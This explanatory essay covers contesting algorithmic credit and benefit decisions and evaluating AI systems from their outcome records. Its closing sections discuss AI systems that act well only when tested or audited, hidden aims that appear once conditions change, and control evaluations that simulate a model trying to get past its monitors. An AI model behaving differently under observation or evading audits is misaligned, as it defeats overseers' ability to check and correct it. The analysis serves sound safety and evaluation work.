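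These checks all hold the lender to its own standards, but Nadia might object to those standards. She might think τ is so high that the lender turns away too many people who would repay, or that a lender shouldn't judge newcomers by a history they had no chance to build. Better information about the model won't settle that dispute. The 14 policy and design experts whom Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed for *Two Means to an End Goal* similarly said that explanations and appeals don't work if the policy behind a system conflicts with the values they are meant to protect.

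### One refusal cannot show a pattern

If the model refuses most recent immigrants, including many who would repay, each of them could receive the same accurate letter as Nadia, and none could tell from it how many others had received one. In a US case against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, the EEOC had the results for many people, so it could show that hiring software rejected older applicants. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023.

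Huang and Grote argue that an applicant can complain of discrimination and demand a review, without any statistics about other applicants, if she would have succeeded had she been white and everything else had stayed the same. They are right, but a lender has little reason to volunteer an explanation that shows this. Such an explanation also wouldn't show how the model treats her group as a whole. A model might respond to race in her case and still have similar error rates for each group. Or it might harm a minority by relying on postcodes, even though changing the race on any one application would make no difference. Finding that kind of harm requires the comparisons between groups described earlier.

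### Knowing the reason does not change the result

The letter does give Nadia some power, because she now knows to build up a longer credit history before applying again. Researchers call this "recourse". It is useful, but it assumes that the lender was right to refuse her, so it is different from contesting the refusal as a possible mistake.

| | Recourse | Contestation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | A better decision next time | A change to this decision |
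| Who has to change something | The applicant | The lender |
| Useful information | Things she can change, such as the length of her credit history | Wrong data, improper factors such as race, and evidence the model left out |
| Interests of the two sides | Often similar | Often opposed |

An explanation that serves one purpose may be useless for another. If Nadia was refused a loan but would have got it with another year of credit history, a higher income, or a different nationality, the lender can choose which of these to tell her. It will probably prefer one that makes her seem responsible for the refusal.

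Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They distinguish information that is enough to trigger a review from information that is enough to overturn the decision. If the credit bureau lost part of Nadia's record, her marriage certificate would justify a review. To have the refusal overturned, she would also need to show that the full record puts her above the cut-off.

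This distinction explains much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers. Huang and Grote adopt the lower standard and find that the right explanation can meet it. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify a reversal and find that the standard explanation tools don't provide it.

Even conclusive evidence needs somewhere to go. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists five ways in which a challenge to an algorithmic decision can fail. Applied to Nadia's loan, they are:

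- Opacity: the lender refuses her without giving a reason.
- Explanation without evidence: she learns the reason but can't check the record or test the model.
- Evidence without a forum: she can prove that her record is wrong, but nobody accepts appeals.
- A forum without standards: a reviewer hears her appeal but can reject it for any reason.
- Standards without remedies: the reviewer agrees with her, and the lender still doesn't correct the record or reconsider the loan.

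A truthful letter solves only the problem of opacity.

### What happened in 168 disputes

Stewart also collected 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, covering jobs, housing, credit, benefits, policing and other areas. He recorded whether the people challenging each decision had full, partial or no access to evidence about how the system behaved. He counted a challenge as successful if it led to a judgment or regulatory finding against the operator, a court order, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

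| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still open | Success rate among resolved cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 31 | 93% (101 of 109) |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% (1 of 11) |

The one success without access was in California, where the state reversed mass lockouts from its unemployment system after a public outcry.

Stewart also compared the quality of explanations. Among people with access to evidence, about 94% succeeded whether they received a detailed explanation or none. The four disputes with a detailed explanation but no access to evidence all failed. This fits his thesis that evidence matters more than explanation, but four cases are very few.

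Stewart doesn't claim that access causes success. Lawyers may refuse cases they can't prove, judges may order disclosure when a claim already looks strong, and people may drop a case when the evidence turns out to be against them. Government agencies had access in all 34 of their resolved cases, and they can choose which cases to bring.

The comparison also depends on only 11 resolved cases without access. One success in 11 could occur by chance even if the true success rate were as high as about 41%. If all 17 open cases without access ended in success, the observed rate would rise to 64%.

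The coding adds more uncertainty. Stewart did all of it himself. When he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, he gave the same answer on access in 94% of them. This shows that he was consistent, but not that another person would agree with him. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the complaint made specific, testable claims and no access if it was vague. That rule could place stronger complaints in the group with access regardless of what their authors had seen.

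The paper's figures also conflict. One table has 11 resolved cases without access, and another has 13. Stewart cites disputes with Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn as examples of access that didn't lead to success, but in his case list he classifies all three as having no access. The list also includes things that weren't legal disputes, such as Amazon's decision to abandon its own hiring tool, which he counts as a success with full access.

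Six of the eight failures with access were lawsuits against online platforms. Stewart attributes them to Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and concludes that evidence is necessary but not sufficient. That conclusion is sensible, but these lawsuits are poor support for it. Courts dismissed them early, before the plaintiffs could obtain the companies' internal records, so "full access" is a strange description of them. Moving the six to the other group would widen the gap, to 101 successes in 103 cases with full access against 1 in 17 without it, but the change would have more to do with the law than with missing evidence.

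The study is therefore best read as a description of disputes that became visible. In those disputes, people who won could nearly always point to evidence of what the system did, but readers can't infer from the study how many more people would win if everyone had such evidence.

### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes letting people test the system that decided against them. He calls this "counterfactual interrogation". Within 30 days of a refusal, Nadia could ask to use a copy of the model, change details of her application and see how her score changed. She would see the score, its margin of uncertainty and her rank among applicants, but not the model's code or training data. The lender would have to keep the version of the model that refused her, because a newer version might give a different result.

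Nadia chooses the changes, so the lender can't select the most convenient explanation. She might enter her full nine years of credit history. If that turned the refusal into an approval, and she could prove the nine years were real, she would have a strong case for overturning the decision. She might also write her address in another format or give her income by the hour rather than by the year. If such a trivial change moved her a long way up the ranking, the lender would have to justify the difference.

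Stewart suggests that a change should give grounds for appeal if any of these things happens:

- It turns a refusal into an approval, or the reverse.
- It moves the applicant by more than 15 percentile points.
- It moves an applicant who is close to the cut-off by more than 5 points.
- At least three changes have effects that fit a known pattern of discrimination.

Applicants might use the tests to learn how to cheat, so Stewart would limit each person to 50 tests, which he thinks is too few to reconstruct a complicated model. He points out that US civil-rights groups have tested landlords since 1968 by sending matched applicants, without the feared abuse. For fraud detection, where cheating is a more serious risk, only licensed representatives or regulators would run the tests. Operators could also cheat by making the model behave better whenever it detects a test, so he wants regulators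 to make unannounced checks.

A bigger problem is that the criteria would probably give almost everyone grounds for appeal. Stewart estimates, without published data, that about 8% of changes would move an applicant by 20 points or more. If the effects were independent, the chance that at least one of 50 tests did so would be

1 − 0.92⁵⁰ ≈ 98%

His limit of 15 points is even easier to exceed. If anyone can trigger an appeal by trying enough changes, appeals don't separate bad refusals from good ones. The lender or a regulator could reduce the problem by setting a short list of tests in advance, or by requiring stronger evidence from people who run more tests.

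But a short list of tests may miss the change that matters. Huang and Grote note that a model might approve an applicant if she were a white man, though changing only her race or only her sex would make no difference. Five characteristics with one alternative each give 31 combinations to test. They favour letting the applicant choose a limited number of tests, partly because unlimited tests could reveal private information about other people. Because applicants may not know what to look for, Huang and Grote would add a case worker who knows the model and the law, which would make the right more useful but also more expensive.

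Testing can't resolve every complaint. It could show Nadia how much her short history counted against her, but not whether people with short histories default more often.

### Current law in Europe

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles Nadia to a copy of her data and, if the decision was fully automated, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation also lets her have inaccurate data corrected. Article 22 allows companies to make fully automated decisions with serious effects only in certain circumstances, such as when a contract requires it. They must then usually let the person ask for human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

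The EU Court of Justice explained in February 2025 how much information Article 15 requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that she asked how the check worked so that she could correct the calculation if necessary.

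The EU Court of Justice held that the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person affected understand which of her data it used and how. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company must give an explanation but need not disclose the algorithm. If a company objects that the information contains a trade secret, it must submit the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests (MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025)).

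The Court also suggested that a company could explain how much the result would have changed with different data. This is close to what Stewart wants, except that the company chooses the example. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to run their own tests and to learn whether equally good models disagree about them. Their reading fits the purpose of Article 22 but goes further than the Court has.

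The EU AI Act adds a right that doesn't depend on full automation. Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from most kinds of high-risk system and the decision significantly affects someone. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, a trade association, notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Nadia could therefore use this right even if an employee had signed the refusal, but it wouldn't entitle her to a different result.

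It isn't clear when applicants can start using the right in Article 86. The Act's general start date of August 2, 2026, which applies to Article 86, didn't change, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. But the high-risk rules for credit scoring were postponed until December 2, 2027, which may delay the right in practice. The Commission's proposed wording, reproduced in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), delays the section that defines which systems are high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring until December 2027, so applicants can't safely count on it before then.

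### The case for explanation

Explanations are still necessary. Nadia can't challenge a refusal effectively if she doesn't know what to challenge. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), the full report of the workshop on government AI, says that understandable notice is a precondition of any appeal, but that an appeal needs more than notice. The Court of Justice similarly sees the right to information about an automated decision mainly as a way for people to use their right to contest it.

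The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to look after their own interests. One of her examples is Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was turned down for low-skilled jobs because of personality tests. An applicant who doesn't know that the test decided his application has no reason to ask whether it measured anything the job required.

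Stewart's finding that the quality of explanations made no difference doesn't refute this. His data include only people who mounted a challenge, themselves or through someone else. They leave out people who never understood that they had a complaint, whom a good explanation would help most.

Some critics still doubt that individual explanations are worth providing. Ordinary people may not have the statistical knowledge to use them, and banks and public offices have often made decisions without giving detailed reasons. Independent experts could instead establish that a system is safe, as they do for medicines. Huang and Grote reply that people would then have no part in decisions about their own lives. Expert approval also wouldn't reveal that eight years are missing from Nadia's file.

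Explaining a decision may matter even when it doesn't affect any outcome. Suppose two lenders make the same decisions and correct their mistakes equally well, but one explains its refusals and the other ignores all questions. The second lender seems to treat its applicants worse, because it uses power over them without accepting that it owes them an explanation. If that is right, Nadia is owed the true reason for her refusal even if the refusal was correct and she doesn't intend to appeal. But she shouldn't have to accept that reason as proof that the lender was right.

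## What a good record of outcomes can and cannot show

Nadia's lender might defend its model with results instead of reasons. Suppose the default rate among its borrowers has fallen from 6% to 5% since it introduced the model, and reviewers have overturned few refusals. Those are good results, but the model may not have caused them. The economy may have improved, or the lender may have tightened its standards in the same month it introduced the model.

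### Comparison with the alternative

A system's effect is the difference between two outcomes:

effect = outcome with the system − outcome for the same people without it

Each applicant goes through only one process, so an evaluator has to use other people's outcomes to estimate what would have happened under the alternative. Last year's applicants are a poor comparison because other things change along with the software, as they did when UnitedHealth adopted nH Predict.

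The comparison can also favour a system. Software that wrongly refuses 6% of benefit claims is an improvement if staff would have wrongly refused 9% of the same claims, but it makes things worse if they would have wrongly refused 4%.

Random assignment is the most reliable way to compare cases the system handles with cases it doesn't. If chance alone decides which cases go to the system, the two groups should be alike in everything else, apart from accidental differences that shrink as the groups grow.

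Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a trial of this kind in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). It took place in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most patients. A tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o read the officers' notes during each consultation and suggested diagnoses and treatments. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who had read the tool's advice about one patient might apply it to the next.

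Experts then counted treatment failures within 14 days:

| | With the tool | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The tool looks slightly worse in the raw percentages, but after the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with it. The raw and adjusted results probably differ because the two groups of officers worked in different places. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw an officer who had the tool, while at another only 90 of 675 did, so the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit. In absolute terms, the tool might prevent 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one.

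The officers' notes improved. Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds that they found the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits in the same network, also found fewer clinical errors but no significant difference in how patients said they were doing. An operator that measured only the quality of notes would have reported success both times. Better notes may help patients a little, but a small benefit is hard to detect because most people with a cough or a fever recover anyway.

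Other medical trials have been more encouraging. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 randomised trials, found that 74.1% had results in a positive direction. The benefits were not necessarily large, and the review also found that technically impressive systems often failed to improve clinical outcomes.

The comparison can also go out of date. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on such tools could erode clinicians' skills. If that happened, a later trial would compare the tool with staff who had become worse at working without it, so the tool would look better than it had at the start.

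### Staggered introduction

An organisation that intends to give everyone the system and won't accept a permanent comparison group can still introduce it in stages and randomise the order. *Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* used this design to test a programme that didn't involve AI. Ten hospitals spent 24 weeks without the programme, then started it one at a time, two weeks apart, in random order. Until the last hospital started, the researchers could compare hospitals that had the programme with those that didn't, and a bad flu season would have affected both groups.

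The trial protocol *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* recommends this design for innovations that people expect to help, where withholding access may be contentious. But the comparison group disappears by the end, so harms that take years to develop will be hard to attribute.

*AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections* describes a staggered study of ePNa, a tool that guides the treatment of pneumonia, in 16 US hospitals. Among 6,848 patients, the odds of dying within 30 days were 38% lower after the hospitals began using the tool. The share of patients whose antibiotics followed the guidelines rose only from 83.5% to 90.2%, and the first dose came eight minutes earlier on average. The fall in deaths is large for such modest changes in treatment. The tool also advised doctors on whom to admit, which may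 have helped, but some of the fall may come from changes over time that the analysis didn't fully remove.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Nadia's lender also knows only whether the applicants it approved repaid, not whether those it refused would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or "label". The same problem affects bail and hiring. A judge who jails a defendant never learns whether he would have returned for trial, and an employer sees the work only of the people it hired.

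Suppose the lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of them default. All 300 refusals could have been right, or all 300 people could have repaid:

fewest possible mistakes = 35 / 1,000 = 3.5%

most possible mistakes = (35 + 300) / 1,000 = 33.5%

A lender can lower its default rate by refusing more people, and the good applicants it turns away won't appear in its figures. A 5% default rate therefore doesn't show whether the lender refused many people who would have repaid.

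Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving extra weight to the kinds of people it has too few of. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that such methods often fail here. If the lender has refused every newcomer, for instance, there are no repaid loans to newcomers to weight more heavily.

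A human decision-maker may also have seen something that isn't in the data. For example, if a judge releases defendants whose employers come to court to vouch for them, those defendants will be more reliable than jailed defendants with identical files. In such cases, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers only a range of possible answers unless the evaluator makes further assumptions. Comparisons between groups also become less reliable. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved borrowers misstate both the accuracy and the fairness of credit models for applicants as a whole.

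The lender could approve a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If it lent to 30 of the 300 and 24 repaid, it would estimate that 80% of the refused applicants would have repaid, though with so few loans the true share could be between about 61% and 92%. The lender would lose money on the six loans that weren't repaid. A court couldn't reasonably release a random sample of defendants it considers dangerous.

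Another solution is to get outcome data from a different source. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a score that helps a child-protection agency in Colorado decide which reported families to investigate. The researchers randomized whether staff could see the score for each household. The agency investigated only about 30% of reports and often learned little about the other families, so the researchers used statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their family.

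Among 4,681 children, those whose families' scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). These results are promising but not conclusive, because their p-values fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. Only 170 of the children were Black, too few to estimate the score's effect on them precisely.

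Breast screening programmes can obtain the missing outcomes by waiting. A woman with a clear scan doesn't have a biopsy, but if the scan missed a cancer, the cancer may be found before her next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues counted these cancers in a randomised trial of 105,934 Swedish women (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). There were 1.55 per 1,000 women when AI helped read the scans and 1.76 when two radiologists read every scan without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

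The trial doesn't show that AI reduced these cancers. But the researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if it was at most 20% worse, and the top of the interval is just inside that limit. Because the AI also reduced the radiologists' workload, evidence that it wasn't much worse is a good reason to consider using it.

### Harms too rare to appear

Screening trials need many women because even a fairly common disease produces only one or two of the cases they count per 1,000 women. Some serious failures of AI systems may be a thousand times rarer, so a system's record can show none simply because the system hasn't been used enough for one to occur.

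If each use has the same independent chance p of a serious failure, the chance of n uses without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit, defined as in the renewal test, is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After a million uses without a serious failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 per million, so a system used 100 million times a year could still cause up to 300 serious failures annually.

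In the Kenyan trial, reviewers attributed no serious adverse events among 4,693 patients to the tool. By the rule of three, the upper limit is about one in 1,600, or 640 serious harms per million patients. The paper's abstract calls the tool safe, but its discussion says that the trial could not detect rare severe harms. The paper cites an estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital stays would require more than 100,000 patients.

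As in the renewal test, unnoticed failures raise the upper limit on the failure rate. If people notice only one failure in ten, a million cases with no noticed failures give a limit of about 30 per million instead of 3.

The assumption of independence is even less realistic, because hospitals that use the same model can all make the same mistake on the same day, unlike individual doctors, whose mistakes vary. If a model gives dangerous advice about a newly approved drug, for example, there may be no failures for a year and then thousands in the week the drug goes on sale. For a fault like this, the evaluator should count weeks rather than uses. By the same formula, 52 clean weeks are compatible with a true rate of nearly three bad weeks a year, even if the model was used millions of times in those weeks.

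Updates also reduce how much of the record applies to the current version. If an operator collected its million uses over ten equally used versions of the model, only 100,000 of them directly concern the current one, and the limit for that version is 30 per million. The operator could argue that most updates change little, but it would have to show this. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of a commercial product. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on past scans. The update seems to have improved results for cancers found at screening. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of them, up from 87.1%. For cancers that appeared between screenings, which were the outcome the trial was designed to measure, the figure hardly changed (44.5% and 45.0%).

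Trials of language models become outdated even faster. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that 62% of randomised trials tested a model family that its developer had since discontinued. The Kenyan trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and its researchers describe their results as a benchmark for that moment.

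The limit applies only to conditions like those in the record. If rural clinics with different diseases adopt a tool built for city clinics, its clean record is weak evidence of how it will perform there. The record is even weaker evidence of how the tool will handle deliberate attacks, because an attacker looks for the one input in a billion that fails.

### Records collected for another purpose

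US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. By the rule above, a company's driverless cars would need to travel almost 300 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse than this average. Lin and colleagues likewise estimate that comparing severe crashes takes hundreds of millions of miles, far more than most reporting schemes capture. Commentators have therefore turned to more frequent events that companies already have to report.

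One example is California's disengagement reports, which record when a test car's automated system gives up control or its human driver takes over. The state collected them to track what each permit holder was doing on public roads, and its Department of Motor Vehicles does not present them as comparisons between companies. The reports leave out tests in other states, on private roads and in simulation. California has also changed its reporting rules, so figures from different years may not measure the same thing.

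Comparing companies by how often their cars disengage can be badly misleading. In an invented example, two companies have equally good cars, which disengage once every 20,000 miles in quiet suburbs and once every 2,000 miles in the city centre, and each company drives 100,000 miles.

| | Suburban miles | City miles | Disengagements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company A | 90,000 | 10,000 | 4.5 + 5 = 9.5 |
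| Company B | 10,000 | 90,000 | 0.5 + 45 = 45.5 |

Company B looks almost five times worse because it tests in harder places. If the public treated the reports as a ranking, Company B would have a reason to stop testing in those places.

Federal crash reports alert regulators to incidents. They don't include miles driven, they can be incomplete or unverified at first, and several companies may report the same crash. Even a study with good mileage data supports conclusions only about the kinds of roads and weather it covered.

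Lin and colleagues' remedy is an "evaluation contract", a statement of what has to be true for the data to support a particular claim. The evaluator starts with the claim rather than with whatever data happen to exist, and addresses five possible mismatches:

| Mismatch | Example from driving | What the contract specifies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construct | A cautious test driver takes over when there is no danger | The ability in question, and why the measured event reflects it |
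| Exposure | Crash counts without mileage | The number of miles, users or decisions |
| Domain | Suburbs compared with city centres | The places, people and conditions that the claim covers |
| Capture | Companies differ in what they can learn about a crash | How events enter the record and who classifies them |
| Governance | The operator chooses the human drivers it compares itself with | Who holds the data, chose the comparison and can check it |

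They also want operators to plan this before deployment, because nobody can recover information that the operator never recorded. The missing reasons for Medicare Advantage reversals are an example.

The contract is a proposal that Lin and colleagues haven't tried on a real system. It also gives outsiders no power to obtain the data. It would probably help most by making weak claims easier to recognise, since an operator that calls its system "safer" would have to state what it is safer than, where, and per how many uses.

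### Whether outcomes reveal aims

Even a well-designed study with enough cases leaves open the philosophical objection that a system may produce good results for the wrong reasons and act differently when its situation changes.

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for business. Until he meets a customer he can safely cheat, his accounts look the same as those of a shopkeeper who cares about honesty.

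Something similar can happen in machine learning without any cunning. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Its perfect training record was equally consistent with aiming to get the coin and aiming to go right.

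Probability theory shows how much a clean record should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has a harmful aim, and that with such an aim it would cause visible harm in one case out of 1,000. A system with a good aim causes none. After 5,000 clean cases,

chance of a harmful aim = (0.1 × 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰) / (0.1 × 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ + 0.9) ≈ 0.07%

But if the harmful aim would affect behaviour only in a situation that hasn't arisen yet, systems with and without the aim are both certain to produce a clean record. The chance that a system has the aim therefore stays at 10%, however many cases the record covers. A good record is strong evidence against aims that would already have caused trouble, but no evidence against aims that would not yet have affected behaviour.

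### Good treatment and good motives

One reply is that people are owed good treatment but not good motives. The shopkeeper's customers paid a fair price, so they have nothing to complain about. A tenant doesn't need her landlord to care about her as long as he repairs the heating. Outsiders can check prices and repairs, whereas demanding good motives leads to assurances that nobody can check.

This reply is persuasive for most of the systems discussed so far. A credit score is a formula with no aims beyond the calculation its developers gave it. It can still go wrong when conditions change, but continued monitoring can reveal that, and the lender can then compensate the people it wrongly refused. The reply is also persuasive for a more capable system if its mistakes show up quickly and somebody can correct them.

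People also care about motives, partly because motives help predict what someone will do next. Judging a system only by its record is reasonable only if we can tolerate a wrong prediction. Like relying on later correction, it fails when the system's first harmful act could do irreversible damage on a large scale, because the record could be good right up to that act.

The reply also fails when a system can recognise a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving, so in that case records from actual use were better than the test.

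An AI system might be harder to catch if it learns which of its ordinary decisions people check. If auditors examine only payments above $10,000, a system that behaves well above that amount and badly below it will have an excellent audited record. This strategy is much less effective when auditors choose cases at random and record outcomes for everyone, not only for those who complain. These measures don't help against a system that behaves well everywhere until it has more access or less supervision.

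### What tests and internal evidence add

Tests before use can create situations that haven't occurred, or that nobody could allow to occur. An evaluator can give an agent a simulated power grid and fake administrator passwords and see what it does with them. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, also describe silent trials, in which nobody acts on the system's output, as in Amsterdam's first test. The cases are genuine, so the system has fewer clues that it is in a test. (Most of the team works for Google, which sells such systems, but they acknowledge that testing before release isn't enough.)

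Evaluators also need to know when to stop testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a rule based on the chance that the next input will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen before. Testing continues until an upper limit on that chance falls below a threshold chosen in advance. A simple estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, shows the idea:

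chance of a new kind of failure ≈ kinds of failure seen exactly once / number of tests

If 10,000 tests reveal 40 kinds of failure and five of them occur only once, the estimate is 5 / 10,000, or 0.05%. Many kinds of failure seen only once suggest that others have not yet appeared. The paper's method gives a guaranteed upper limit instead of an estimate, but its simplest version assumes that the test inputs are independent and come from the same source as those in real use. It therefore has the same weakness as the 3/n rule.

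Vadlamani and colleagues describe "control evaluations", another kind of test, which Greenblatt and colleagues developed and which doesn't depend on the system's aims. The evaluators simulate a model that is trying to get past its monitors and measure how well the safeguards hold. If the safeguards stop a model that is trying as hard as it can to cause harm, they should also stop an equally capable one whose good behaviour was only temporary. A more capable model might still find a way through that the simulated attacker missed.

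Evidence from inside a model could help distinguish aims that have so far produced the same behaviour. Two models may both reach the coin even though one internally tracks the coin and the other tracks only the edge of the level. Researchers could also look for an internal state that represents being tested, suppress it, and run the test again. If the model then behaves worse, its earlier score overstated how well it behaves.

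Such methods are better at raising an alarm than at ruling one out, because current readings of internal states are incomplete. Suppose, for illustration, that an examination detects 60% of harmful aims and wrongly raises an alarm about 5% of harmless models. If an evaluator starts with a 10% chance of a harmful aim and the examination finds nothing, then

chance of a harmful aim = (0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 4.5%

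That is more than any number of clean cases could achieve for the system in the earlier example, whose harmful aim would stay hidden until its situation changed. The risk would still be far too high for a system that could shut down a hospital's power supply. The operator could limit such a system's access so that a person has to approve each irreversible step, and extend its powers only as the evidence improves.
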